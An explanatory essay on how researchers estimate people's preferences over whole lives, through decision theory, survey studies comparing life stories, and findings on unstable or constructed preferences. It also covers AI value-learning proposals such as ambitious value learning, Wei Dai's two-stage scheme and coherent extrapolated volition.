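# Learning what people want from their choices between possible lives

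## What is a preference over future lives?

A life preference is a person's ranking of one whole life above another, or of one way the rest of a life could go above another. Economists try to estimate life preferences because decisions about speed limits, environmental standards and health insurance depend on how much people value longer or healthier lives. AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Some researchers in this field propose that an AI could learn how people want their lives to go, partly by asking them to choose between described lives, and then act on what it learned. This proposal assumes that people already hold such preferences, mostly unspoken and only partly formed, and that careful questions can bring them out.

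*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented American adults with about 30,000 choices between two lives, with the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In one example, the first life is that of Mia Cassopolis, who grows up in Knoxville, Tennessee, in a family that struggles for money. Her mother dies when she is four. She forms a folk band with her brothers, tours with them, quarrels with them about the music, collects cowboy boots, and never marries or has children. She earns $83,000 a year and dies of meningitis at 73, four days after the diagnosis. The second life is that of Ryan, a head pastor. He and his wife Melanie have a joint income of $124,000, go mountain biking on free Saturdays and try unsuccessfully to adopt a child. He struggles to balance his congregation's needs with his family's, and he dies of pancreatic cancer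 at 79.

### From one choice to a utility function

Someone who answers "Ryan's" has expressed a preference for Ryan's life over Mia's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. This one is subjective because it is the person's own ranking, and Ryan's life need not be better in any impersonal sense. It is also comparative, so the person may think that both lives are good or that neither is.

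Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. A person weakly prefers Ryan's life to Mia's if she finds it at least as desirable. If she also finds Mia's at least as desirable as Ryan's, she is indifferent between them. Otherwise, her preference is strict. Her comparisons form an ordering if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, of any two lives, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers Ryan's life to Mia's, and Mia's to some third life, she weakly prefers Ryan's to the third.

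Preferences over lives are complete only if, for any two lives, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not the same as being indifferent, so it does not meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the condition as fairly compelling when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but much less so when someone has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Lives differ in many respects at once, so comparing them seems more like the second case. A person with partly formed preferences, which settle some comparisons but leave others open until the person thinks about them, does not yet meet the condition.

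Transitivity can also fail because different features stand out in different comparisons. Suppose there is a third life, that of Carl, who dislikes his warehouse job, raises three children and dies at 61. A reader might prefer Ryan's life to Mia's for its security, Mia's to Carl's because she loves her work, and Carl's to Ryan's because Ryan's failed adoption stands out next to Carl's three children. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see nothing irrational in such circular preferences, since different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. The money pump is a practical argument against circular preferences. A person who has them would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, minus the money. This argument works only where people can trade the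 options and attach payments to them, so it has some force for careers and rather little for completed lives.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Preferences over a finite set of lives can be represented this way if and only if they are complete and transitive. If we have only the ranking, any numbers in the right order will do, so Carl 0, Mia 1, Ryan 2 works as well as Carl 0, Mia 1, Ryan 500. But such numbers are no use for comparing decisions that involve risk. Suppose one decision leads with equal chances to lives numbered 2 and 4, and another to lives numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the lives in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second decision now has the higher average.

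Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this with lotteries. Suppose someone ranks Carl's life lowest, Mia's in the middle and Ryan's highest. We offer her a choice between Mia's life for certain and a lottery that gives Ryan's life with probability p and Carl's otherwise, and vary p until she has no preference between the two. If that happens at p = 3/4, Mia's life is three quarters of the way up the scale from Carl's to Ryan's, so if we set u(Carl) = 0 and u(Ryan) = 1, then u(Mia) = 3/4.

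Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this to be done consistently. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four axioms, which apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes:

- Completeness, as above.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Continuity: if a person ranks L below M and M below N, some probability p makes her indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N with probability 1 − p.
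- Independence: swapping one prize in a lottery for a prize she likes better never makes the lottery worse. If she prefers Ryan's life to Mia's, she also prefers a coin toss between Ryan's and Carl's to a coin toss between Mia's and Carl's.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The axioms also fix her utility function except for its zero and unit. We could have given Carl's life a utility of 1 and Ryan's 5, and Mia's would then have to be 4.

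Each axiom rules out something that a seemingly sensible person might do. For example, someone who would not accept any chance of a life of torture, however small, to move from Mia's life to Ryan's violates continuity. In laboratory experiments such as the Allais paradox, people have made choices between gambles that contradict the theory's predictions. The theorem also doesn't determine which lives are good. It turns consistent preferences into numbers, but it can't supply a preference that the person lacks.

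### A finished life, one's own future, and the world

The term "life preference" can obscure whose life is being judged. Mia's and Ryan's stories describe completed lives, which the reader sees from the outside, knowing how they end. *Living Large or Long* (Chandra et al., 2025), the registered plan for the human survey, proposed randomising the income and the age at death in each story. The choices would then show how much income people would give up for another year of life, without anyone having to weigh a tiny change in the risk of dying. The drawback is that these lives are distant from the reader's own. Choosing Mia's life means taking on her childhood, her talent and her brothers, and leaving one's own family out of consideration.

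*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking what people want for the rest of their own lives, given what they already have. Its 3,358 respondents rated aspects of their current lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to them, such as a few more points of their family's happiness or a few more points of having their cultures and traditions honoured. Respondents valued one point of "your children's health" 67 times as much as one point of the average aspect. A story about Ryan could not reveal this, because the children are the respondent's own. What people want also depends on their current circumstances. Older respondents valued physical health more, probably because they have less of it. Still, choosing between changes of one to eight points, with everything else held fixed, is very different from choosing between two possible versions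 of the next forty years.

A whole future of the world includes more than one person's life. People care about relatives, justice, traditions and strangers as well as themselves, and these concerns affect what they choose. A person can want Ryan's life for herself and still want a world with touring folk bands in it. Even a complete ranking of the lives she would want for herself wouldn't settle how many people there should be, or how unequal their lives may be. An AI that learned only which lives people would pick for themselves would have to get its view of the world's future from somewhere else.

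### What people say and what they do

Stated preference is what people say they would choose, and revealed preference is what their actual choices imply. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, preferences are almost automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choice. The study of completed lives more or less requires this view, because people can prefer Mia's life to Ryan's even though nobody has ever been able to choose between them, just as people prefer some lottery prizes to others without being able to choose which one they win.

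Abdel Haq and colleagues give several reasons not to trust actions automatically, even though they look like stronger evidence because people have to give something up to act. People leave their seatbelts off while believing life is priceless. Economists have inferred the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but those jobs differ from safe ones in other ways too, the people who take them are unusual, and hardly anyone judges small risks of death well. Actions also depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student's choice of degree, for example, depends on where she thinks it will lead. A completed-life story removes this last problem because it tells the reader how everything turns out.

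Survey answers have their own weaknesses, because respondents give nothing up by answering and may report the preferences they would like to have. Benjamin and colleagues found that respondents gave higher values to aspects of life that sound socially desirable, though this accounted for only 15% of the variation in values across aspects. They also cite Lusk and Schroeder (2004), who compared hypothetical with real payments. People making hypothetical choices may overstate how much they would pay in total, but the amount they would pay for a little more of something did not differ significantly from what people paid with real money. That is reassuring about stated trade-offs between goods people can buy, but no one can run the same check on whole lives. If a person says that relationships matter more to her than income and then takes the better-paid job, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether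 she chose out of weakness or gave a flattering account of her preferences.

### What an AI would have to learn, and what that assumes

Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of giving it a fixed goal, because even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it, so that it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. This function can depend on the whole history of the world. Developers of language models already use a less ambitious, related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two outputs, engineers train a second model to predict those choices, and they then train the language model towards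 outputs that the second model scores highly. The comparison has the same form as the one between Mia and Ryan. But if a rater prefers one answer about changing careers to another, she has only ranked two pieces of text, and we learn very little about which career she wants.

Going from choices like these to an AI that acts on people's preferences over future lives depends on five claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

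1. The preferences exist. Abdel Haq and colleagues build this into their formal model, in which each person simply has preferences over life courses, and these do not depend on which other lives are on offer. The rival view is that people construct an answer while they read. A similar dispute runs through the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*. People act in contradictory ways, so perhaps no true utility function exists for them. One reply is that we could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. That does produce a function, but only for someone who already grants that the ranking exists.

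2. They are stable enough to measure. When people in the completed-life survey saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. Two different people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, and coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. So the answers carry something that belongs to the person and lasts at least a month. Abdel Haq and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to people answering as if at random about 30% of the time. Their model leaves no room for people changing their minds in between, which could produce the same figures.

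3. Questions can reach them. A stable answer might come from a stable shortcut, such as always taking the longer life. The order of the two stories also had a statistically significant effect on people's choices, although it has nothing to do with either life. Chandra et al. planned a battery of tests of whether the choices reflect underlying preferences, which is a fair sign that they did not think the matter obvious.

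4. An AI can generalise from the answers. The survey varied incomes, ages at death and some sentences within 28 basic stories. An adviser to real people would face lives unlike any of the 28, and would have to know what this particular person wants, which is harder than knowing what most people want.

5. Different people's answers can be combined. Suppose two people both rank Carl, Mia and Ryan in that order, and both put Mia's life exactly three quarters of the way up. For one of them the scale may run from a living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to not quite so bad. They would make identical choices between these lives and between any lotteries over them. An AI that had learned both utility functions perfectly would still need some further principle before it could add them together.

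## How would an AI use what people say about the lives they want?

An AI that has someone's answers about the lives she wants still needs a rule for turning them into a goal. In ambitious value learning, the AI treats her answers as one more kind of behaviour, like her purchases or quarrels, and looks for a utility function that explains all of it. Wei Dai suggested trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go over anything else they do. An older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, coherent extrapolated volition, depends less on what people say now than on a prediction of what they would want if they knew more.

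### Behaviour in every possible situation

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah presents ambitious value learning as a possible solution to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI. The scheme only has to provide a definition, however impractical it would be to carry out. Shah therefore allows the AI unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from situations that will never occur. For example, researchers could place a person in a simulated world of any complexity, give her false memories of her life so far, and record what she does.

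Suppose the person is Anna, a nurse in her thirties. The AI would know her whole policy, meaning what she would do next after any sequence of experiences, including ones in which she grew up in a monastery, inherited a fortune at twenty, or went to prison for something she hadn't done. From this policy it would infer a utility function over histories of the world, then choose the actions with the highest expected utility.

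An AI could imitate Anna using the policy alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, often aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. But an AI that knew what Anna was trying to achieve could find ways of achieving it that she would never have thought of.

Unlimited data and computing power also remove some practical problems. A real AI might act on a utility function before it had finished learning it. It might learn a function from ordinary life and then apply it to a world that AI had transformed, where it no longer fitted. Its search might also stop at a function that fits the data better than any similar one but worse than a very different one. If ambitious value learning fails even without these problems, better engineering will not make it work.

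Shah wrote in the comments that the proposal is difficult and probably not what researchers should aim for. It was still a natural place to start. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, a summary for a Cambridge reading group, called it the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety, and almost the only one available to someone who expects AI to pursue long-term goals. *Value Learning*, the series that Shah's essay opens, later questions whether an AI needs a utility function at all. Practical methods make a related assumption. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), both inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

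### Mistake models

To do better for Anna than she does for herself, the AI has to know when she is failing to get what she wants. A mistake model is an assumption about when a person's choices or statements fail to reflect what they want. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah gave the example that today he would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30 days. But when the thirtieth day comes, he may want the one chocolate immediately instead of waiting another day for two.

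At least three mistake models fit this behaviour. If Shah's mistake is impatience, he really wants two chocolates, and a helpful AI would make him wait. If his mistake was to plan without considering how much he would want chocolate on the day, the AI should give him the one chocolate. Or perhaps he made no mistake and his preference changed. Watching Shah eat more chocolate would not show which model is right, since all three predict the same behaviour. The same problem arises when someone plans at 25 to leave a well-paid job at 40 and then stays.

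One response is to have the AI learn a person's biases together with her goals, without assuming what the biases are. Shah described a paper of this kind on AXRP. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both biases and goals, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported.

A commenter on Shah's essay objected more broadly that even if an AI learns what people want from data, so that nobody has to write it down, its designers still have to specify which part of the world counts as the person, how to treat her contradictions, and how to infer goals from her actions. They can get these choices wrong, just as they could get a hand-written goal wrong. Shah replied that the next posts in his series made nearly all of the same points.

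### Would a different life make a different person?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-standing contributor to AI safety (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*), raised another problem with the simulated lives. He argued that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values. The Anna who grew up in a monastery might value obedience and silence, and the AI would learn from her choices what she values, rather than what Anna the nurse values. If so, the AI could not build one complete and consistent utility function for Anna from such lives, however much data it had.

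Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, so that the simulations would keep Anna's real memories and vary only what happens next. He also thought the objection, if correct, applied to much more than ambitious value learning. If different experiences make different people with different values, then in his view there is no single function for an AI to maximise, which is a problem for any design in which an AI maximises expected utility for humans.

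Another commenter, Lukas, thought it obvious that a different past would have made him a different person. He wrote that he might have different values now if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. An AI that starts from the present person can handle that case by treating everything up to now as part of who he is. Future influences are harder to handle because, as Shah pointed out, someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but never hears B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears only B.

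Lukas agreed, but he hoped that what he now considers very important would rarely become unimportant merely because he heard arguments in a different order, so long as nobody was pushing him in unhelpful directions. That may well be true of some people, although nobody in the discussion gave evidence of how many. Another commenter suggested that values might change in regular ways, so an AI could learn the range of values Anna might come to hold. Shah asked what the AI would then optimise. The AI could know that Anna might become either devout or indifferent to religion and still not know which future to help bring about.

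### Learning in two stages

Dai's proposal was to let the present person choose the conditions under which her values develop. He sketched it in a few sentences:

1. The AI learns from the present Anna how she wants her life to go *before* she has worked out her full utility function. She might want a safe and supportive place to think, people to talk to, and help from the AI with the philosophical problems involved. She might also want safeguards, and no other powerful influences on her thinking. Dai called the result a partial utility function, and left open whether it should take some other form.
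2. The AI uses this information to compute a distribution of future lives that she would prefer. Some would include more solitude, others more conversation, and they could lead her to different conclusions.
3. The AI learns her full utility function from those lives only.

The second and third steps make up Dai's second stage. In the sketch, Anna doesn't have to live through any of these lives first, because the AI computes them. The AI also no longer has to reconcile the nurse with the girl in the monastery, or with a version of Anna who spent ten years as the target of skilful advertising, because Anna's present wishes determine which possible futures count as evidence.

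The sketch doesn't explain how to get from many preferred lives to one utility function. Suppose that in 60% of them Anna ends up giving Ryan's life a utility of 1, Mia's 0.8 and Carl's 0. In the other 40% she gives Mia's life 1, Carl's 0.5 and Ryan's 0. Averaging gives Ryan's life 0.6, Mia's 0.88 and Carl's 0.2, so the AI would favour Mia's. If each future version of Anna had one vote, Ryan's life would win by 60 to 40. Averaging also assumes that the future Annas' utilities are on a common scale, which is as hard to establish as it is for two different people. So even with a single person, the AI needs a rule for combining different preferences.

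Dai also mentioned the possibility of building an AI so good at answering philosophical questions, including confused ones, that a person could ask it, "What is my utility function?" The AI would do almost all the work, but people would have to recognise a good answer with no independent way to check it. One question in Dai's interview with Forethought is whether we need to solve metaphilosophy, roughly how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it, before relying on AI for such answers.

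### Can people be wrong about how they want their lives to go?

Shah replied that the two-stage proposal was still a form of ambitious value learning, with more structure built in. The AI would attend first to the small part of Anna's policy that contains her answers about how she wants her life to go, and then to her behaviour in the lives those answers pick out. He compared the proposal to AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go while using a search method its designers had fixed in advance, though he called the analogy mediocre.

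The built-in structure contains a mistake model. Shah described it as assuming that anything people do could be mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models and said it could work. But this assumption about people might be false. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

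Dai conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, or at least that his wishes were not the best ones he could have. He wanted protection from an AI's arguments about his values only because he knew of no safe way to hear them. If he had known of one, he might have avoided the trouble and risk of working out his values alone. Shah agreed that the proposal would therefore fail to find the true utility function, though it might find one close enough for a great future.

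Dai's example is hard for the proposal to handle because his wish depends on a reason. If an AI recorded only "no arguments about my values", it would keep obeying the wish after the reason no longer applied. If it also recorded the reason, it would have to judge when its own arguments had become safe, which Dai did not trust an AI to do. Asking people why they want something would give the AI more information, but it would still have to make that judgement.

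People also answer inconsistently, as they did when shown the same pair of completed lives twice. An AI could allow for random errors by asking the same question several times. A consistent error is more serious, because the first stage selects the evidence for everything that follows. If Anna wrongly believes that she thinks best among people who agree with her, the AI will compute futures full of such people, and the Annas in those futures may never find out that she was wrong.

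### Is there a true utility function to find?

Shah and Dai had both spoken as though Anna had a true utility function that the AI might or might not find. To answer the objection that someone who makes contradictory choices can't have one, Shah replaced the term with a description: a function that picks out whichever actions would lead to the best universe we could have. This requires only a ranking of possible sequences of actions, and he thought it very reasonable to suppose that such a ranking exists.

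One commenter found the replacement as obscure as the original, because he did not know how to define "best" in terms of anything people could observe or test. If he tried to rank the sequences himself, he would face many difficult judgement calls and worry about getting them wrong. He expected people always to fear falling short of a standard they could not properly describe. But he allowed that some future discovery might improve our thinking about values as much as the discovery of cognitive biases had improved our thinking in general.

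Shah accepted that he was making a claim about what is best and assuming that a best mistake model exists, but he did not think that model had to be independent of human judgement. This leaves room for a modest version of the two-stage proposal, in which the AI looks for conclusions that Anna would endorse after thinking in the way she wanted to. Shah's other reassurance, that missing the target might make the outcome only very slightly worse, is harder to assess, because measuring how much worse an outcome is requires an agreed standard of what would have been best.

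### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, and had become more like the people they hope to be. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box B would get him what he wants, even though he asked for box A. The proposal applies the same reasoning to much harder cases, such as whether someone would still want Ryan's life if she understood what leading a congregation is like.

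This proposal has a mistake model too. It treats a person's present wishes as mistaken wherever a better-informed and more thoughtful version of the person would reject them, and the AI trusts that later version. This handles Dai's example better than the two-stage proposal does. If there were a safe way to hear the AI's arguments, the extrapolated Dai would know about it and might no longer want protection from them. But the present Dai could do little to check the AI's prediction of what he would come to want. In the two-stage proposal, he could at least read and correct what the AI had recorded about his wishes in the first stage.

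Extrapolation also faces the problem of arguments A and B. A person's mood when she first hears an argument could affect whether she comes to trust it, and that could affect which arguments she accepts later. Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 different orders. To handle disagreement, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act where the extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they do not, which is what "coherent" refers to. Critics doubt that much agreement would remain. Defenders reply that any honest extrapolation would probably still lead to a good future, even if different extrapolations led to different futures. Nearly every path would probably leave Anna wanting to avoid a painful death at forty, but it is much less clear that they would all lead her to the same view on whether to have children.

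*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that Armstrong's agenda would combine people's partial preferences into a utility function, which keeps it closer to their present thinking. The other three proposals divide the work between people and the AI as follows.

| Proposal | What people provide | What the AI works out | Where the AI trusts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Their behaviour in every possible situation | A utility function that explains the behaviour, allowing for mistakes | Wherever the mistake model permits |
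| Dai's two stages | Their wishes for their lives while they work out their values | Which future lives fit those wishes, and a utility function learned from those lives | In what they say about how they want their lives to go |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Their present minds as a starting point, with no particular answers required | What they would want with more knowledge and thought, and where those wishes agree | After the extrapolation |

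The question in Dai's first stage is about the conditions in which someone wants to think, including whom she talks to, how much an AI helps her and who may try to persuade her. Choices between Mia's and Ryan's lives do not quite answer it, because Mia's story describes her brothers, her boots and her income but very little about how she came to want what she wanted. A survey for the first stage could use two stories that differ in how a woman forms her views. In one, she might talk over every major decision with an AI and change her religion at fifty as a result. In the other, she would make her decisions without an AI and keep the faith she grew up with.

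## Do people already have these preferences, or do they form them when asked?

Hardly anyone has compared a life of talking over every major decision with an AI to a life of deciding without one. Someone asked to choose between them in a survey might report a preference she already had, or form one as she reads. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about this. At one end is the view that people have articulated values. They already know what they want on most questions, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end is the view that people have only basic values and must derive an answer to anything more specific. In between is the view that people have partial perspectives, or settled opinions on some aspects of a question that don't yet add up to an answer.

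Suppose a researcher asks Anna, the nurse, to choose between Mia's life and Ryan's. If she has articulated values, she already has a ranking and answers from it. If she has only basic values, she knows that she cares about love, security and doing something well, but has to work out on the spot what these imply for a choice between a folk singer's life and a pastor's. If she has partial perspectives, she may be quite sure that she would hate touring and would not want to lose her mother at four, but she has never compared being in a band with being married. The three views make different predictions about what happens when the researcher comes back.

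| View | The same question again | The question in different words | The two lives in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated values | The same answer, apart from slips | The same answer, if Anna understood both versions | The same answer |
| Partial perspectives | The same answer where her settled views decide it | A different answer when the wording draws attention to something she had not weighed | A different answer in some close comparisons |
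| Basic values | The same answer only if she derives it in the same way | Often a different answer, because the wording suggests another place to start | Often a different answer, because the first life sets the terms for judging the second |

Repeating the question is the weakest of these tests. Most people who saw the same pair of life stories a month apart made the same choice, but they could have remembered their answers or worked them out the same way both times. We learn more by changing the question in a way that shouldn't affect the choice, as psychologists have done since the 1960s.

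### Labile values

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it an article of faith among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out. An AI that learns which lives people prefer by asking them relies on the same belief. Fischhoff and his co-authors thought it often fails for complex and unfamiliar issues, where people may not know what they want. The values people express are then labile, meaning that small changes in how a researcher asks the question can shift them. For example, people find a sure loss more acceptable when the researcher calls it insurance.

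According to *Measuring Labile Values*, the person asking the questions can cause random errors, systematic errors or unduly extreme judgements. Asking more questions of the same kind would reduce only the random errors. Fischhoff and his co-authors suggested that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure, in which the questioner admits to helping the respondent create her values as well as express them. They acknowledged that even the greatest care might leave her values inconsistent.

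### Preference reversals

If people have a ranking and report it, two methods of asking for the same ranking should give the same result. Psychologists call this procedure invariance. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic designed pairs of bets to break it, and tested them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a typical pair:

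- The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose between them, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% priced the riskier one higher. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. Some people persisted in this pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that a money pump worked on them in practice.

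Economists did not welcome this result. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen explanations that would have made it irrelevant to economics. One was that participants might behave unusually because the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with special incentives, an option to express indifference, and economists in charge. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Another economist, Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses. This reduced the reversals somewhat but did not eliminate them.

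A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between these explanations by also offering people a certain sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but prices it at 8 chips and the riskier one at 14. The researchers also ask her to choose between each bet and 11 chips for certain. If she takes the 11 chips over the riskier bet, she has overpriced that bet by the standard of her own choices. Circular preferences explained only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from the difference between choosing and pricing, and overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

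Slovic and his colleagues explained the overpricing by compatibility, meaning that a person who has to answer in dollars focuses more on the features of a bet that are in dollars. When they replaced the money prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occurred without risk. When participants were offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

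Choosing looks biased if we judge it by matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. When respondents chose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match. If length of life is the most important attribute for Anna, she may give Ryan's six extra years more weight when choosing between his life and Mia's than when naming the income that would make Mia's life just as good.

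These results are hard to reconcile with articulated values, at least for bets and road safety. They are weaker evidence against people having preferences at all, since Anna could have a stable preference that choosing reveals and pricing distorts, or the other way round. Slovic warns against concluding from the word "overpricing" that the choices are the true preferences. The experiments don't settle which method an AI should rely on, and a developer who trains an AI only on choices has picked one without any argument for it.

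### Orderly answers at arbitrary levels

Answers can also be consistent with each other and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more, but students still offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. The economists called this coherent arbitrariness. A researcher who saw only the differences between one student's offers would think the student had stable preferences.

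*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They asked people how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but both groups gave almost the same multiples. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 of the standard loss and the second rated it at 0.89. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' average multiples had a correlation of 0.94. So the groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse and by what ratio, but the implied cost of a death caused by alcohol was about $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second.

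Gregory and colleagues think that people can have strong values that they do not represent in money, so we can't conclude that the respondents didn't care about deaths. They order goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries, through appliances, cars and homes, to clean air and endangered species, whose value people may not link to money at all. Parts of a life differ in the same way. People have practice at trading higher rent for a shorter commute, but almost none at trading income for an extra year at the end of life. An AI might therefore learn correctly from someone's answers that she thinks losing ten years of life is much worse than losing five, while its estimate of the income that would compensate her depends on which incomes happened to appear in the survey.

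Gregory and colleagues also disagree with many economists about whether to trust people's judgement of a whole good or their separate judgements of its parts. The economists they cite put more trust in judgements of the whole. Gregory and colleagues point to evidence that people faced with complicated options use only some of the information, and fewer cues than they say they do. They prefer to help people judge the parts and then combine the results. With a completed-life story, people must judge the whole, which means weighing perhaps a dozen features together. But a life may be good because of how its parts fit together. Mia's quarrels with her brothers, for example, are about music that they all love, and separate ratings of family and work would miss that.

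### Can experience uncover stable preferences?

In 1996, Plott replied to the psychologists with the discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that people have stable preferences, but that their first answers to an unfamiliar problem are a poor guide to them. With practice, feedback and something at stake, people find out what they want and their choices become more consistent. If so, experiments that record only first attempts would measure inexperience, much as a person's first game of chess shows little about how well she could play.

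The evidence on preference reversals partly supports him. The reversals persisted when people could trade bets in an experimental market. But Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to stop contradicting themselves about bets.

People who become consistent with practice may have discovered a preference they already had, or they may have built one under pressure. Someone who loses money because she chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher can stop the losses by lowering her price for the riskier bet or by choosing it instead. If she were discovering an existing preference, we would expect her to reach the same one from different starting points, for instance whether she practised on choices first or on prices first. Testing this would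 do more to settle the dispute than further evidence that practice makes people consistent.

The hypothesis is less useful for choices between whole lives, because people cannot try several lives and compare them. A person who becomes a teacher at 25 finds out how teaching went, but never how a career in law would have gone. Feedback on some choices takes decades. The experimenters penalised people in the markets for wanting incompatible things, but nobody does this to her. Some experiences, like having children, may also change what a person wants, in which case her later answer does not simply correct her earlier one.

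People still have experience with some parts of the lives they compare. Most have tried several jobs, many have lived both alone and with others, and a nurse like Anna has seen enough people die to have a better informed view of a painful last year than most respondents. Under Plott's hypothesis, an AI has reason to rely more on Anna's answers about night shifts than on her answers about fame. A developer could easily learn what experience respondents have by asking which parts of a story they have lived through.

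### Discovering preferences and creating them

People who work on AI alignment have had a similar argument. One writer had doubts about applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to people, and suggested that AI safety puts too much emphasis on discovering our preferences and too little on creating them. The writer hypothesized that all human preferences are transient, and consist of flashes of good or bad feeling towards some idea. If that is right, someone deciding between the city and the country has no existing ranking of the two to consult. She feels a flash of pleasure at the thought of a garden and another at the thought of a restaurant open at midnight, and any ranking she reaches is one she forms from such feelings.

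One commenter thought this went too far, arguing that there is usually something we really want, or would want if we were more rational and better informed. On this view, most people who tried both city and country life would clearly prefer one, and their preference would not depend heavily on the path they took. But the commenter accepted that we sometimes have to create values because there is nothing to discover.

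That seems plausible for city and country life, although nobody offered data. But a clear preference after a trial doesn't quite prove that the person had it before. Someone who spends three years in a village makes friends there and learns to garden, and may prefer the village because of those years. The commenter's claim about paths is therefore the one that matters. Testing it, like testing Plott's hypothesis, means asking whether she would still have preferred the village if she had tried the city second. Even if most people's preferences about where to live passed this test, that would tell us little about choices people cannot try and then undo.

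Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* argues that preference is the wrong thing to look for in any case. It defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much future reward a situation will lead to. On this definition, people have values before anyone asks them a question, even if they don't have a ranking of lives. This is close to the basic values end of Fischhoff's range. It gives an AI values to discover, but leaves open how to get from them to a choice between Mia's life and Ryan's.

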